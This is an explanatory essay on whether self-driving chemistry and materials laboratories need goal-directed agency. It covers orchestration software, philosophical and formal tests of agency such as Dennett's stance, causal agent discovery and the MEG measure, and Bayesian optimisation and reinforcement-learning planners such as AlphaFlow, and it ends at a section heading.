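# Do autonomous laboratories need goal-directed agency to run closed-loop experiments?

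## What is a self-driving laboratory, and when does a system count as goal-directed?

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses experiments, machines carry them out, and the software uses the results to choose the next ones. The closed loop is this repeated cycle of designing, making, testing and analysing. Many self-driving laboratories are used in chemistry and materials science to find, for example, a better catalyst, dye or thin film, where there are far more possible recipes than anyone could test. A campaign is a series of these experiments run towards one stated objective, within set limits of time, material and safety.

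Writers often describe self-driving laboratories as agents. Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery*, write that AI turns these laboratories from rigid automation into "reasoning-driven scientific agents". Writers also use such language for AI scientists, which are AI systems meant to carry out research, from question to conclusion, largely by themselves. But the parts that close a loop can include a timer, a statistical model, or a person who steps in when a robot arm jams, and the word "agent" fits some of these much better than others.

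### One turn of the loop

Lee and colleagues count three elements in a self-driving laboratory: automated instruments, AI that proposes hypotheses and experiments, and orchestration software that coordinates the two. Dividing the work more finely, into an experiment chooser, an orchestrator, instrument drivers, robots and people, helps show where goals come in. *Integrating autonomy into automated research platforms* (Canty, Koscher and colleagues, 2023) gives an insider account of a platform at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that has all five and looks for small dye-like molecules.

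People begin the cycle by specifying a molecule's absorption spectrum, how readily it should dissolve in octanol relative to water, and how fast it should decay under light. The experiment chooser, here a group of machine-learning models, predicts which molecules are likely to have those properties. Planning software works out how to synthesise them and arranges the reactions on 96-well plates. The resulting workflow, which lists the order and duration of every operation, goes into a database.

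The orchestrator then takes over. This is the software that schedules jobs, moves samples between instruments and records what happened. At MIT it directs four programs. One runs a liquid handler, another a robotic arm, and a third a chromatograph and mass spectrometer that separate and identify the products. The fourth runs a storage carousel, a plate reader, a high-temperature reactor and a lamp that imitates sunlight. Canty and colleagues call these programs "agents", by which they mean little more than a program with a job and some latitude in doing it.

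The orchestrator and the programs exchange very short messages. The orchestrator sends a command such as "hplc_semiprep" (purify this plate on the chromatograph), and the program looks up the details in the database. Driver code then translates them into commands that the particular pump or valve accepts. Manufacturers have no common standard for these commands, so the team wrote the driver code by hand for each instrument. The program sends back one of four replies: success, equipment busy, a recoverable error, or an error that needs a person.

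The orchestrator chooses the next job by a fixed procedure. It gathers the workflows whose earlier steps are complete and groups tasks that must follow one another at set intervals. It discards any group that needs equipment already in use, then simulates the movement of plates around the platform and discards any group that would cause gridlock. It ranks the rest by the age of the workflow and by how overdue the task is. The team did not try to compute the best overall schedule because the workflows change too often to justify the computing time.

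Other orchestrators use different scheduling rules. AlabOS, one of several that Lee and colleagues compare, reserves all the equipment a task needs before the task starts, whereas OCTOPUS, built for laboratories with many users, fits jobs into idle time. Neither rule specifies why an experiment is worth doing.

The instruments then measure the products, the results enter a second database, and the chooser's models learn from them before the next turn. People remain present throughout to repair what the software cannot, and Canty and colleagues deliberately let people do tasks that they do more efficiently than a machine. Lee and colleagues judge that current laboratories still depend heavily on human supervision.

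*Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey centred on materials such as gels and polymers, expresses the loop in symbols. At cycle *t*, the history *h<sub>t</sub>* consists of past actions and observations. The decision software selects an action *a<sub>t</sub>* from *A(h<sub>t</sub>)*, the set of experiments feasible given that history. The laboratory runs the experiment and returns an observation *o<sub>t</sub>*, which may be a number, a spectrum, an image or a failure signal. The action and observation become part of the history, and the cycle repeats.

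In the simplest case, each experiment is expensive and gives one result, and the software only has to choose the settings. It often does this by Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method for choosing such trials. The problem is harder when the action is a whole protocol with intermediate measurements and delayed effects, because the software must then look several steps ahead. Chen and colleagues call whatever makes the selection an agent, but this label is part of the notation, and a printed table that pairs every possible history with a next experiment would also count as an agent under it.

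### Exact instructions and goal-oriented commands

Engineers in the field draw a distinction between automation and autonomy that is close to the question of agency. Canty and colleagues found that "autonomy" was used to mean automation combined with machine learning, research indistinguishable from a human's, or simply automation. They propose using "automation" for making a process occur without human intervention, and "autonomy" for a design in which feedback and adaptive decision-making give the system "agency over the manner of its actions".

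Automated and autonomous processes need different kinds of instructions. An automated process needs exact, unambiguous ones, such as what volume to move from which vessel into which well, and when. Its designer must foresee every reasonable eventuality, but another laboratory can then reproduce the procedure exactly. An autonomous process takes a goal-oriented command and needs information about its context to carry it out. On the MIT platform, for example, the program that receives the command "prepare_wellplate" uses live data about the experiment and the equipment, and the name "reaction_plate" in a workflow refers to any compatible plate that is free. The same command can therefore lead to quite different machine movements on different days.

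The four MIT programs can also alter the workflow. After a batch of reactions, a program can add isolation steps for each reaction that succeeded, which nobody could have specified at the outset. If it cannot complete a task, it can change other tasks or insert new ones to work around the problem. Common laboratory languages are less flexible. Autoprotocol supports only fixed workflows, and χDL allows loops with feedback but no branching. Canty and colleagues acknowledge that flexibility makes the platform slower and harder to manage and scale, and that a finished workflow may look very different from the one the designer proposed.

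Autonomy in this sense requires rather little, though. Canty and colleagues count ordinary process control, such as adjusting a heater to hold a reactor at its set temperature, as autonomy at the task level. Their example at the platform level is equipment that configures itself, and at the workflow level it is automated error recovery (returning a run to a usable state after a fault). They also say that the first generations of partly autonomous platforms used hard-coded logic. A scripted pipeline, in which people write the steps and responses in advance, including branches for known failures, can thus accept goal-oriented commands and respond to context. Accepting a command that contains a goal does not establish whether the program itself has one.

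The distinction does help to classify replanning, which means changing the next step because of a result. Replanning happens at three levels. The lowest is the settings, as when one batch of dye decomposes and the next is run cooler. The second is the workflow, where replanning might add a purification step or change the order of operations. The highest is the research question, as when poor results lead someone to give up on light-stable dyes and ask why these molecules decay at all. The MIT platform replans settings and workflows, but people choose its three target properties.

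Zhu and Cai (2026) point out in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that Coscientist and ChemCrow, two better-known chemistry systems controlled by a language model, also worked with research goals and tools that people had prescribed. They add that a system can execute its protocol, measure correctly and reason consistently, yet still investigate the wrong question.

### What makes behaviour goal-directed

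A system is goal-directed, in the sense that matters for the loop, if it chooses actions because of their expected effect on an outcome, so that its choice would change if those effects did. A campaign usually has an objective function, a number to raise or lower, such as yield or cost per gram, but this makes the system goal-directed only if some component uses that number to select actions. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several ways to tell when a component does this, and they disagree about simple cases.

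The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the most influential account, starting with *Intentional Systems* (1971). An intentional system is one whose behaviour we can, at least sometimes, explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Dennett contrasts this intentional stance with two others. We take the physical stance when we predict a thing's behaviour from its material and the laws of physics, and the design stance when we predict it from what its makers built it to do. A strong chess computer is too complicated for even its designers to predict either way, but an opponent can predict its moves fairly well by assuming that it wants to win and can see the board. We take up the intentional stance because it works, as Philip Johnson-Laird put it in *Dennett's Ark* in the London Review of Books.

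A thermostat is the hard case because the intentional stance works there too. Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, spells out the description: the device closed the switch at noon because it perceived that the room was below 65 degrees, wanted it at 65, and thought that closing the switch would help. This gives the right prediction, but anyone who knows how the switch works could make the same prediction without mentioning wants.

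Bennett's answer is a unity condition, which requires goals to unify behaviour that no single mechanism covers. A hungry animal seeks food in many ways, in response to different sensory inputs. No single chemical mechanism covers all of this behaviour and nothing else, but the behaviour is unified by the fact that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. A single mechanism covers everything a thermostat does, so saying that the thermostat wants something does not unify its behaviour any further.

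In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett sets out two opposing views on whether beliefs are a matter of objective fact. On one, having a particular belief is an objective, internal fact about a person, like having a particular virus. On the other, it depends on interpretation, more like having style or talent. Dennett takes a position between the two, holding that the patterns in people's behavior are real but can be seen only by predicting that behavior from the beliefs and desires we attribute to them. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a forum essay on what this means for AI safety, recommends that people stop debating whether a system "is an agent" and instead discuss how much sense it makes to treat it as one, given what they know about it.

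That advice is more useful to outsiders than to engineers. A visiting chemist may reasonably think of the MIT orchestrator as wanting to clear its queue, but the programmer who wrote the ranking rule doesn't need to. A test that depends less on how little the observer knows would help us decide which component of a laboratory supplies the goal-directedness.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define an agent causally, as a system that would change its policy (its rule for what to do in each situation) if its actions began to have different effects on the world. They contrast a firm with a rock. A firm sets its price to maximise profit, and would set another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock may happen to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

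Their worked example is a mouse on three squares in a row. It starts in the middle and chooses left or right, but because of ice it moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) and going left 30 per cent. If the mechanism that places the cheese is changed so that the probability of it being on the right is only 0.1, the odds reverse. A mouse that knows this goes left instead, and that change of policy is the evidence of agency.

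A further experiment distinguishes the mouse's goal from the means it uses to reach it. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse will stop adjusting to how slippery the ice is, which shows that position was only a means of getting the cheese.

A system can adapt only to changes it has a chance to learn about, so the test must be applied carefully in a laboratory. Kenton and colleagues address this by imagining that the game is repeated many times, with the change in force each time. A stirrer that runs slow for a whole campaign affects hundreds of results, which some component might learn from. If the stirrer stalls only once, in one well, the system may have nothing to learn from, and its failure to adapt is then weak evidence that it isn't goal-directed.

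By this test, a thermostat is not an agent, because if its heater were replaced with a cooling unit, it would still switch the unit on whenever the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooling unit, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. They reach the same conclusion about a policy produced by reinforcement learning, a method that trains software by rewarding good outcomes, because the training process adapts but the finished policy in general does not. Similarly, a script in a self-driving laboratory may not adapt if its steps start to have different effects, while the script together with the people who rewrite it each week does.

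Kenton and colleagues' answer is yes or no. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, wanted a matter of degree, and returned to Dennett's idea that ascribing a goal is justified so far as it helps to predict. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, compares two predictions of what a system will do. One assumes that the system is pursuing a certain goal with some degree of skill. The other assumes that it picks among its options at random. The score is the amount by which the first beats the second:

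$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi^{*}\in\Pi_U}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi^{*}(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

Here π is the policy the system actually follows, and *U* is the utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it would be for the supposed goal. *D* is a decision, Pa<sub>*D*</sub> is the information available when the system makes it, and |dom(*D*)| is the number of options. For each attainable average utility, the set Π<sub>*U*</sub> contains the model policy π* that attains exactly that average and is otherwise as random as possible. The set therefore includes policies that pursue the goal poorly as well as ones that pursue it perfectly. 𝔼<sub>π</sub> is an average over what the system actually does.

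MacDermott and colleagues also use a mouse, this time without ice. The mouse sees the cheese on its left or right and goes towards it with probability 0.8. The best-fitting model policy predicts its moves with an average log-probability of −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, the natural logarithm of one half, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

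By this definition, doubling the utility function doesn't change the score, and a system that cannot affect an outcome scores zero for it. The maximum score rises with the number of options, so a program that picks one recipe out of a thousand could score up to 6.9 on a single choice, a figure that isn't directly comparable with the mouse's. The score also depends on how easy the goal is to reach. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the region that counted as success in a small simulated world from one square to four, the score of an optimal policy fell, because doing well was now weaker evidence that the policy was pursuing the goal. By the same reasoning, a laboratory that finds a good catalyst among candidates that nearly all work provides little evidence that it has a goal.

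The two approaches disagree about the thermostat. Suppose the room is either too cold or too warm and the switch is either on or off. A working thermostat always makes the right choice, so it scores 0.69, the same as the perfect mouse. With the cooling unit fitted, it makes the wrong choice every time but still scores 0.69, because MEG in its basic form treats a system that reliably defeats a goal as just as directed as one that reliably achieves it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such cases a negative score, which would at least show that something had gone wrong.

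The results of both methods depend on how one models or observes the system. Kenton and colleagues' method requires the modeller to mark some variables as mechanisms, and MacDermott and colleagues show that it finds an agent in one diagram of the mouse example but not in another diagram of essentially the same situation. They concede that their own measure, MEG, depends on the circumstances in which one observes the system, so two almost identical policies can receive very different scores. MEG also depends on which outcomes one measures. For example, any deterministic system can look perfectly goal-directed if the outcome measured is its own output.

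*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tries to address the limits of judging goal-directedness from behaviour alone. It tests agents under controlled changes to the environment and on tasks with several goals, and also probes the model's internal representations.

The causal test is the more useful of the two for analysing a laboratory component by component, because engineers can swap a reagent, recalibrate a pump or edit a simulator and see how each component responds. The wiring diagram also shows the mechanisms. Under MEG, a system can be goal-directed to a greater or lesser degree.

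### Six things that can last

Neither approach determines how long a goal lasts, and a campaign may run for weeks. Zhu and Cai warn against treating persistence as a single capability and distinguish six kinds, each listed here with a laboratory example.

| Kind of persistence | What lasts | In a laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | The state of a conversation, from one turn to the next | A chemist asks a language model for a recipe, then for "the same, but cooler" |
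| Task | A job that can pause and resume | A plate waits overnight for the chromatograph, and the orchestrator continues from the first unfinished step |
| Episodic memory | Observations and reflections from earlier occasions | A note that the previous workflow left residue on a pipette |
| Skill | Procedures learned on earlier tasks and kept in runnable form | A purification routine that worked on one batch, saved for the next |
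| Environment | The state of the world, which stays changed or goes on changing unobserved | Solvent evaporating from a plate in the storage carousel |
| Authority | Credentials or permission to act after the original request | An account that can still start the furnace after its owner has left the project |

One of these can easily exist without the others. Evaporation happens without software, and the MIT platform had no sensors to track it. When one step had to follow another within a limited time, the scheduler allowed no gap between them. Authority can remain in force after everyone has forgotten why it was granted, so Zhu and Cai want explicit rules for renewing and revoking it.

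None of the six is the same as persistent goal-directedness, in which one component carries a goal across tasks and interruptions and finds new means when the old ones fail. A campaign can lack this and still appear to pursue a single goal. The objective may be kept in the campaign record, the stored account of the objective, limits, samples, results and decisions from which a run can be resumed. Each morning, a new task-scoped agent could read that record, pursue the objective until evening, and keep nothing afterwards except what it wrote down. Over three months, ninety such agents would have worked on the same objective in turn.

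Success on single tasks is also poor evidence that a system pursues longer-term goals. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if today's actions can affect next week only through tomorrow's state, a system must be at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow as towards next week. The reverse need not hold, so a program that reliably finishes today's plate may not be directed towards any goal beyond it. Zhu and Cai found much stronger public evidence for agents that complete bounded episodes than for agents that manage obligations over weeks or months.

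### Three questions for each component

The distinctions above reduce to three questions that one can put to any part of a laboratory.

1. Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?
2. Were its possible responses listed in advance?
3. Would it carry on unchanged if restarted from the stored record?

The first is Kenton and colleagues' test, with their condition that the component must have some way to learn of the change. The second is whether a component can find new means when the old ones fail, and its answer is partly independent of the first. For example, a chess program that searches ahead chooses its moves for their effects, but only from the list of legal moves. The third is where the persistence lies. If a fresh copy of the component, given the campaign record, would do what the old one was going to do, then whatever persisted was in the record. The record here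 must mean the account of the campaign, because a complete snapshot of a program's internal state would restart any program unchanged, and every program would get the same answer.

A thermostat would not act differently if the heater began to cool the room. It has only two responses, on and off, and the manufacturer fixed both. After a power cut, it needs only its set temperature and a fresh reading to carry on exactly as before.

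A human chemist differs on all three counts, though less sharply than one might expect. A chemist who is told that the hotplate now cools changes the plan immediately, without needing repeated trials. On a routine shift, a chemist works largely from a written procedure, so much of the list of responses does exist in advance. When the procedure fails, the chemist may go beyond that list by trying another solvent, borrowing a colleague's column, telephoning the supplier about a suspect bottle, or deciding that the molecule was never worth making. Together, these options involve replanning at all three levels.

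The third question is the hardest to decide. A colleague who took over with only the notebook could continue the campaign, but wouldn't know about the chemist's doubt about that bottle unless someone had written it down, and would probably run a different experiment next. The better the notebook, the smaller this difference. If the notebook were lost instead, the chemist would still want the result and would start by reconstructing the record.

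## Does choosing the next experiment require an agent?

The experiment chooser looks more like an agent than any other part of a self-driving laboratory, because it decides what the robots do next. It often uses Bayesian optimisation, which *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes as the preferred algorithm for many problems in tuning chemical reactions. Not every laboratory relies on it alone. A-Lab, which makes inorganic powders, also draws on recipes from the literature. But the whole Bayesian optimisation procedure can be written in a few lines, so it is a good case for examining how much agency choosing experiments requires.

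### How Bayesian optimisation picks an experiment

The procedure starts from a dataset *D* of past experiments, each stored as a recipe and its result. In a simple example from *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a robot makes 250-microlitre mixtures of water and red, yellow and blue food colouring, trying to match the light absorbance of a target mixture at three wavelengths. It makes the first 12 mixtures at random, and then the software chooses 36 more, one at a time.

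Before each choice, the software fits a surrogate model, a quick-to-compute statistical approximation of the experiment. This is usually a Gaussian process, which is based on the assumption that similar recipes tend to give similar results. For any recipe *x*, tried or untried, it gives a predicted mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which measures the prediction's uncertainty. The uncertainty is small near recipes the robot has already made and grows with distance from them. Qin and colleagues fit one Gaussian process for each wavelength.

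The software then computes an acquisition function α, which scores how worthwhile it would be to run each candidate. Candidates score well if the surrogate predicts a good result, or if it is so uncertain about them that the result might be very good. The next experiment is the candidate in the search space *X* with the highest score, given the data so far:

$$x_{t+1}=\arg\max_{x\in X}\;\alpha(x\mid D_t)$$

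The robot runs that experiment, the software adds the result to the dataset, and the calculation starts again.

One common acquisition function is expected improvement. It is the average amount by which a recipe would beat the best result so far, where a recipe that fails to beat it counts as zero:

$$\mathrm{EI}(x)=(\mu-f^{*})\,\Phi(z)+\sigma\,\varphi(z),\qquad z=\frac{\mu-f^{*}}{\sigma}$$

Here *f*\* is the best result so far, φ(*z*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *z*, and Φ(*z*) is the area under the curve to the left of *z*.

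Suppose the best yield so far is 60 per cent. The surrogate predicts 62 for candidate A, with a standard deviation of 2, and 55 for candidate B, with a standard deviation of 12. For A, *z* is 1 and the expected improvement is 2 × 0.841 + 2 × 0.242, or about 2.17 points. For B, *z* is −0.42 and the expected improvement is −5 × 0.338 + 12 × 0.366, or about 2.70. The software therefore runs B, even though B's predicted yield is below the current best. B is less likely than A to beat 60 (34 per cent against 84), but would beat it by more on average when it did (about 8 points against 2.6).

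The result for B also changes the surrogate's predictions for similar recipes. Suppose candidate C is similar to B and has a predicted mean of 54, a standard deviation of 12, and a correlation of 0.9 with B in the surrogate. Suppose also that A is unrelated to both and that measurements are exact. The expected improvements are then as follows.

| Candidate | Before running B | If B yields 41% | If B yields 70% |
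|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.17 | 2.17 | under 0.001 |
| B | 2.70 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 2.37 | under 0.001 | 1.07 |

Before the software runs B, C ranks second. If B yields only 41 per cent, the surrogate's prediction for C falls to about 41 and becomes less uncertain, so C drops below A in the ranking and the software runs A next. If B yields 70 per cent, the software runs C next, because A has almost no chance of beating 70. The software uses the same formula for every choice, though an onlooker might say that the laboratory gambled on B and then either played safe with A or pressed its luck with C.

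### A function from a dataset to a recipe

The chooser is a function that takes a dataset and returns a recipe, and it doesn't need to store anything between calls. If someone deleted the program after every experiment, reinstalled it and loaded the data, it would propose the same recipe as if it had never been deleted, given the same settings and any random seed. Some programs save the fitted surrogate, but only to avoid refitting it. In Möller and colleagues' system, a separate service stores each campaign's observations and settings and records how the optimiser arrived at each suggestion.

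The chooser's only information about the laboratory is the dataset, so an error there directly affects the next experiment. Möller and colleagues describe a campaign in which a robot mixed ethanol with a detergent and measured the angle at which a droplet met a surface, with a target of 65 degrees. The campaign program, written by a language model, recorded every failed evaluation as 180 degrees, a very poor result. One failure was a mixture with 60 per cent ethanol, which the robot could not make from its stock solutions. The next eight suggested mixtures all contained less than 20 per cent ethanol.

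Two more measurements failed near the best mixtures found by then, because a backlight had shifted slightly and the camera software could not find the edge of the droplet. Each failure was recorded as 180 degrees, so the optimiser, which followed its rule correctly throughout, treated a promising region as a bad one. The language model later identified the mistake in how failures were recorded and, with the operator's approval, started a new campaign from the 18 valid observations. The best angle then reached 68.1 degrees.

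The objective is also an input that people can change. In another campaign by Möller and colleagues, on a light-driven reaction, the optimiser first balanced yield against a score that rewarded using less reagent and light. After 20 valid experiments, the operator asked the system to optimise yield alone. The system moved the old results into a new campaign with the new objective, and within three experiments the best yield rose from 48.5 to 58.8 per cent.

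### Mobile robots with and without an optimiser

In *A mobile robotic chemist*, Burger, Maffettone and colleagues (2020) used Bayesian optimisation on a much larger problem. Their free-roaming robot searched for better photocatalysts, materials that use light to produce hydrogen from water. It ran 688 experiments in eight days, in a space of ten variables, and found mixtures six times more active than those it started with. Even with only five settings for each variable, there would be nearly ten million possible recipes, and testing them all at 86 a day would take more than 300 years. The software chose recipes in batches, and the robot processed each batch together.

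Before the robot started, people chose the reaction, the ten variables and the quantity to maximise. *Autonomous mobile robots for exploratory synthetic chemistry* (Dai, Vijayakrishnan et al., 2024), a later paper from the same group, points out that this workflow could do only one type of chemistry and used only one type of measurement, which gave a single number. The search could drop an ingredient that made the results worse, but it could not add one that people had left off the list.

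Dai and colleagues used rules instead of an optimiser because they wanted to explore reactions that can give many different products, where no single number measures success. Their robots carried samples from a synthesis machine to a mass spectrometer, which measures the masses of the molecules, and a nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) instrument, which gives evidence about their structure. Software graded each measurement as a pass or a fail, and in the main screening steps it advanced a reaction only if both measurements passed. Experts chose the reactions and wrote the criteria beforehand.

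In one run, the software screened six reactions and passed five. It had the synthesis machine repeat those five on a larger scale, checked that the products matched, and then tried each product in two more kinds of reaction. This took almost four days, and people stepped in only to restock chemicals and supplies. In another run, 2 of 18 combinations of ingredients passed a screen for molecular cages and similar structures. The software ordered six repeats of each and tested whether the products would hold smaller molecules inside them.

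Dai and colleagues judged that the software made essentially the same choices as a medicinal chemist would have. The software did not predict the effect of any choice. If scaling up began to spoil every reaction, it would reject the products but keep ordering a scale-up for each new reaction that passed the screen. It is therefore not goal-directed by Kenton and colleagues' causal test, and is a scripted pipeline even though it chooses experiments. Dai and colleagues do not call their workflows closed-loop, because the workflows optimise nothing, but the results did determine what the machine made next.

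The rules also missed a product that had unexpectedly closed into a ring. Its molecular weight was unchanged, so mass spectrometry could not distinguish it from the intended product. A person noticed the difference in the NMR data, and X-ray diffraction confirmed it. An optimiser that maximised the signal at the expected mass would have missed the ring too. Another sample passed the NMR test but failed the mass spectrometry test, and its full structure is still unknown.

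### Where choosing one step at a time falls short

Expected improvement scores each experiment as if no others would follow, so it is poorly suited to the multi-step protocols with delayed effects that Chen and colleagues describe.

It can also go wrong when changing the equipment is expensive. One remedy is to subtract costs from the score. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) gives a rule of this kind for self-driving laboratories:

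$$a_t=\arg\max_{a\in A}\left[\,\mathbb{E}\,U(y,a)+\eta\,I(\omega;Y_a\mid D_t)-\lambda\,\mathrm{Cost}(a)-\kappa\,\mathrm{Risk}(a)\right]$$

*U* is the value of getting result *y* from experiment *a*, and *I* is the information the experiment is expected to give about ω, the unknown facts under study. The weights η, λ and κ set the importance of information, cost and risk, respectively.

This rule still considers one experiment at a time. Suppose that changing a furnace's temperature carries a penalty equivalent to 3 points of yield, and that each of the next three experiments at the new temperature would gain 2 points. A one-step rule compares the first 2-point gain with the 3-point penalty and keeps the current temperature, however many times the calculation is repeated. A rule that counts all three experiments finds a total gain of 6 points, which exceeds the penalty, so it selects the new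 temperature.

Lookahead methods make this kind of comparison in general. Let *V<sub>k</sub>(D)* be the value of having *k* experiments left after history *D*, which includes the present state of the equipment. Then

$$V_k(D)=\max_{a}\;\mathbb{E}_{y}\left[\,r(a,y,D)+V_{k-1}\big(D\cup\{(a,y)\}\big)\right],\qquad V_0=0$$

where *r* is the immediate gain minus any cost. For each experiment, the program imagines the possible results, works out the best continuation after each one, and takes the average. With one experiment left and *r* defined as improvement on the best result, this reduces to expected improvement.

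The calculation grows quickly with each extra step a system looks ahead. With 100 candidates and 10 possible results for each, looking two steps ahead means scoring 100,000 combinations, and three steps means scoring 100 million. Practical systems therefore look only a few steps ahead or simulate only some of the possible futures.

### AlphaFlow

Volk, Epps and colleagues (2023) built AlphaFlow, a laboratory that uses reinforcement learning to plan ahead. It grows a shell of cadmium sulphide around tiny crystals of cadmium selenide inside a single 10-microlitre droplet. At each step, the software can add oleylamine (which keeps the crystals stable), a sulphide, a cadmium salt, or formamide (which washes the droplet). There are more than a trillion possible sequences of twenty additions.

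After each addition, instruments measure the light that the droplet absorbs and emits. The software represents the droplet's state by its last four additions. This assumes that earlier additions no longer matter, which Volk and colleagues acknowledge will not always be true. A group of neural networks predicts the reward for each possible next addition, and a separate model estimates the chance that the droplet will remain usable. The software simulates sequences four additions ahead and discounts later rewards by the chance that the droplet will still be usable. It then picks the first addition by a rule that, like expected improvement, favours both high predictions and uncertain ones. The equipment makes only that addition and measures the result, and the software retrains its models and plans again.

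The first campaign began by testing every possible order of three additions, and 45 per cent of these ruined the droplet. After 920 additions, the team told the software to stop exploring and use the best sequence it could find. The software then repeated a cycle of five additions, two fewer than the conventional method needs. After six cycles, the main absorption peak had shifted 26 nanometres further than with the conventional sequence, a sign of a thicker shell, and the crystals' light emission was 450 per cent higher. Part of this advantage depended on the age of the starting solution. With an older solution, the conventional sequence stopped thickening the shell after three cycles, but with a fresh one, both sequences kept thickening it through all six.

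Looking ahead mattered because the benefit of oleylamine is delayed. In a second campaign, which tuned the volume and reaction time of all 20 additions, the amount of oleylamine in the first addition did not visibly affect the immediate reward, but it determined whether the droplet would fail two or three additions later. The software also sometimes chose steps that temporarily lowered quality to get a better result later.

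Volk and colleagues compared AlphaFlow with Bayesian optimisation in a simulation of the second campaign. In 100 simulated experiments, Bayesian optimisation never found 20 settings in a row that kept the droplet usable. AlphaFlow found a workable set after four experiments and eventually reached 94 per cent of the best known reward. The comparison does not isolate the benefit of lookahead, because the Bayesian optimiser had to choose all 40 numbers at once and learned only from the final result, while AlphaFlow received a measurement after every addition. Volk and colleagues also built the simulator from data that AlphaFlow had collected, and they note that Bayesian optimisation might have done better if it had gathered its own.

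AlphaFlow plans, but people decided what it should plan for. A simple weighted sum of the measurements rewarded additions that shifted the absorption peak quickly while damaging the crystals. Volk and colleagues then tried rewarding the rate at which quality improved as the peak moved, but a bad early step made the later recovery look like progress. The final version counted only real gains in quality. AlphaFlow could not have detected either problem, because it judged success by the reward itself.

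### Optimisers and planners in 2026

Chen and colleagues recommend Bayesian optimisation for separate or weakly linked trials, planning for protocols whose structure is already known, and reinforcement learning where the software has to discover how the steps interact or fail. They add that learning purely by trial and error on real equipment is rarely practical, so a learning system usually needs simulators, old data or prior knowledge. AlphaFlow is an exception because its droplets are tiny and it can measure them repeatedly.

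Several systems keep the Bayesian optimiser and add a language model to guide the search, but they give the model different amounts of control. In *Multi-Agent LLMs for Adaptive Acquisition in Bayesian Optimization* (2026), the model only sets how much weight exploration gets, and a separate step generates the candidates. The model has more control in *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (2026), where it can adopt, adjust or override the optimiser's proposal and change the optimiser's settings during a run.

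In Möller and colleagues' system, the language model writes a campaign program that then runs largely without it. The program repeats the Bayesian loop with fixed settings, and a monitor calls the model when something needs interpreting. Their light-driven reaction campaign lasted five days and eight hours, but the model and its tools were active for only two hours and 16 minutes. For most of the campaign, the program kept choosing experiments according to the objective while the language model was inactive.

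*Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (Hur and Lee, 2026) proposes extending this division of labour to measurement. The software would predict the result of an expensive test from a cheap one, such as a metal's strength from its hardness, and order the expensive test only when the prediction was too uncertain. The plan is for a laboratory still under construction and has no results yet. Deciding when to order the expensive test would require a threshold on uncertainty but no memory of earlier decisions.

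### Is an optimiser already goal-directed?

One might object that an optimiser already meets every requirement for having a goal. It has an objective function, compares how its options are expected to score on it, and chooses the best.

An optimiser is goal-directed if that means choosing actions because of their expected effect on an outcome. If someone changes a reagent so that heating lowers the yield instead of raising it, the optimiser will move to cooler recipes after some poor results. A thermostat whose heater has been replaced with a cooling unit will keep cooling a cold room. Some language models do worse than the optimiser on a similar test. Hur and Lee cite a 2025 experiment in which Gupta and colleagues shuffled the results they gave to language models that were designing experiments, and the models' choices often stayed the same.

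It seems fairer to count the optimiser's change of recipe as adaptation than to say that its policy is the whole rule for turning datasets into recipes, which never changes. Kenton and colleagues' test allows a system to learn of a change before responding to it, and their mouse could also be described as following a fixed rule that turns what it learns about the cheese into a direction.

The optimiser's goal is still narrower than the chemist's, because real yield affects its choices only through the number recorded in the dataset. If a faulty detector gave high readings for cloudy solutions, the optimiser would start to favour them.

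On MacDermott and colleagues' measure, MEG, how goal-directed an optimiser is depends on which outcome is tested. An optimiser that always picks the candidate with the highest expected improvement gets the maximum score for pursuing expected improvement, but that score is not very informative because the program computes expected improvement itself. Its score for pursuing real yield depends on how good the surrogate is. The optimiser clearly fails Jonathan Bennett's unity condition, because a single formula covers everything it does, so saying it wants a high yield explains nothing more.

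The objection does not show that the optimiser has persistent goal-directedness. The optimiser keeps no state between experiments, so a fresh copy with the same record would continue in the same way, and it can only propose recipes within a search space that someone else defined. Choosing the next experiment therefore requires at most goal-directedness that lasts for one calculation, and Dai and colleagues' rules do not require even that. AlphaFlow extends the calculation to four additions, but it too could restart from its data, and it could not propose a fifth reagent.

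That limit matters when the search space is wrong. In the droplet campaign, Möller and colleagues' system reached a lowest angle of 67.8 degrees, at the highest ethanol concentration the robot could make. The language model concluded that 65 degrees was probably out of reach with those two ingredients and recommended changing them. In a computer search for porous materials, most of the combinations the optimiser could propose were impossible to build, and the language model redefined the search space to exclude them. The optimiser could not have done either, because it could only propose points in its existing search space.

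## Does forming and testing hypotheses require an agent?

An optimiser can find a good recipe without representing why it works. Scientists usually want an explanation as well, and since the early 2000s the computer scientist Ross King and his colleagues have built laboratories, which they call Robot Scientists, that propose and test explanations. The first, which they reported in 2004, worked out what certain yeast genes do, though biologists already knew this. Its successor, Adam, worked on questions that nobody had yet answered.

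### From a metabolic model to a growth test

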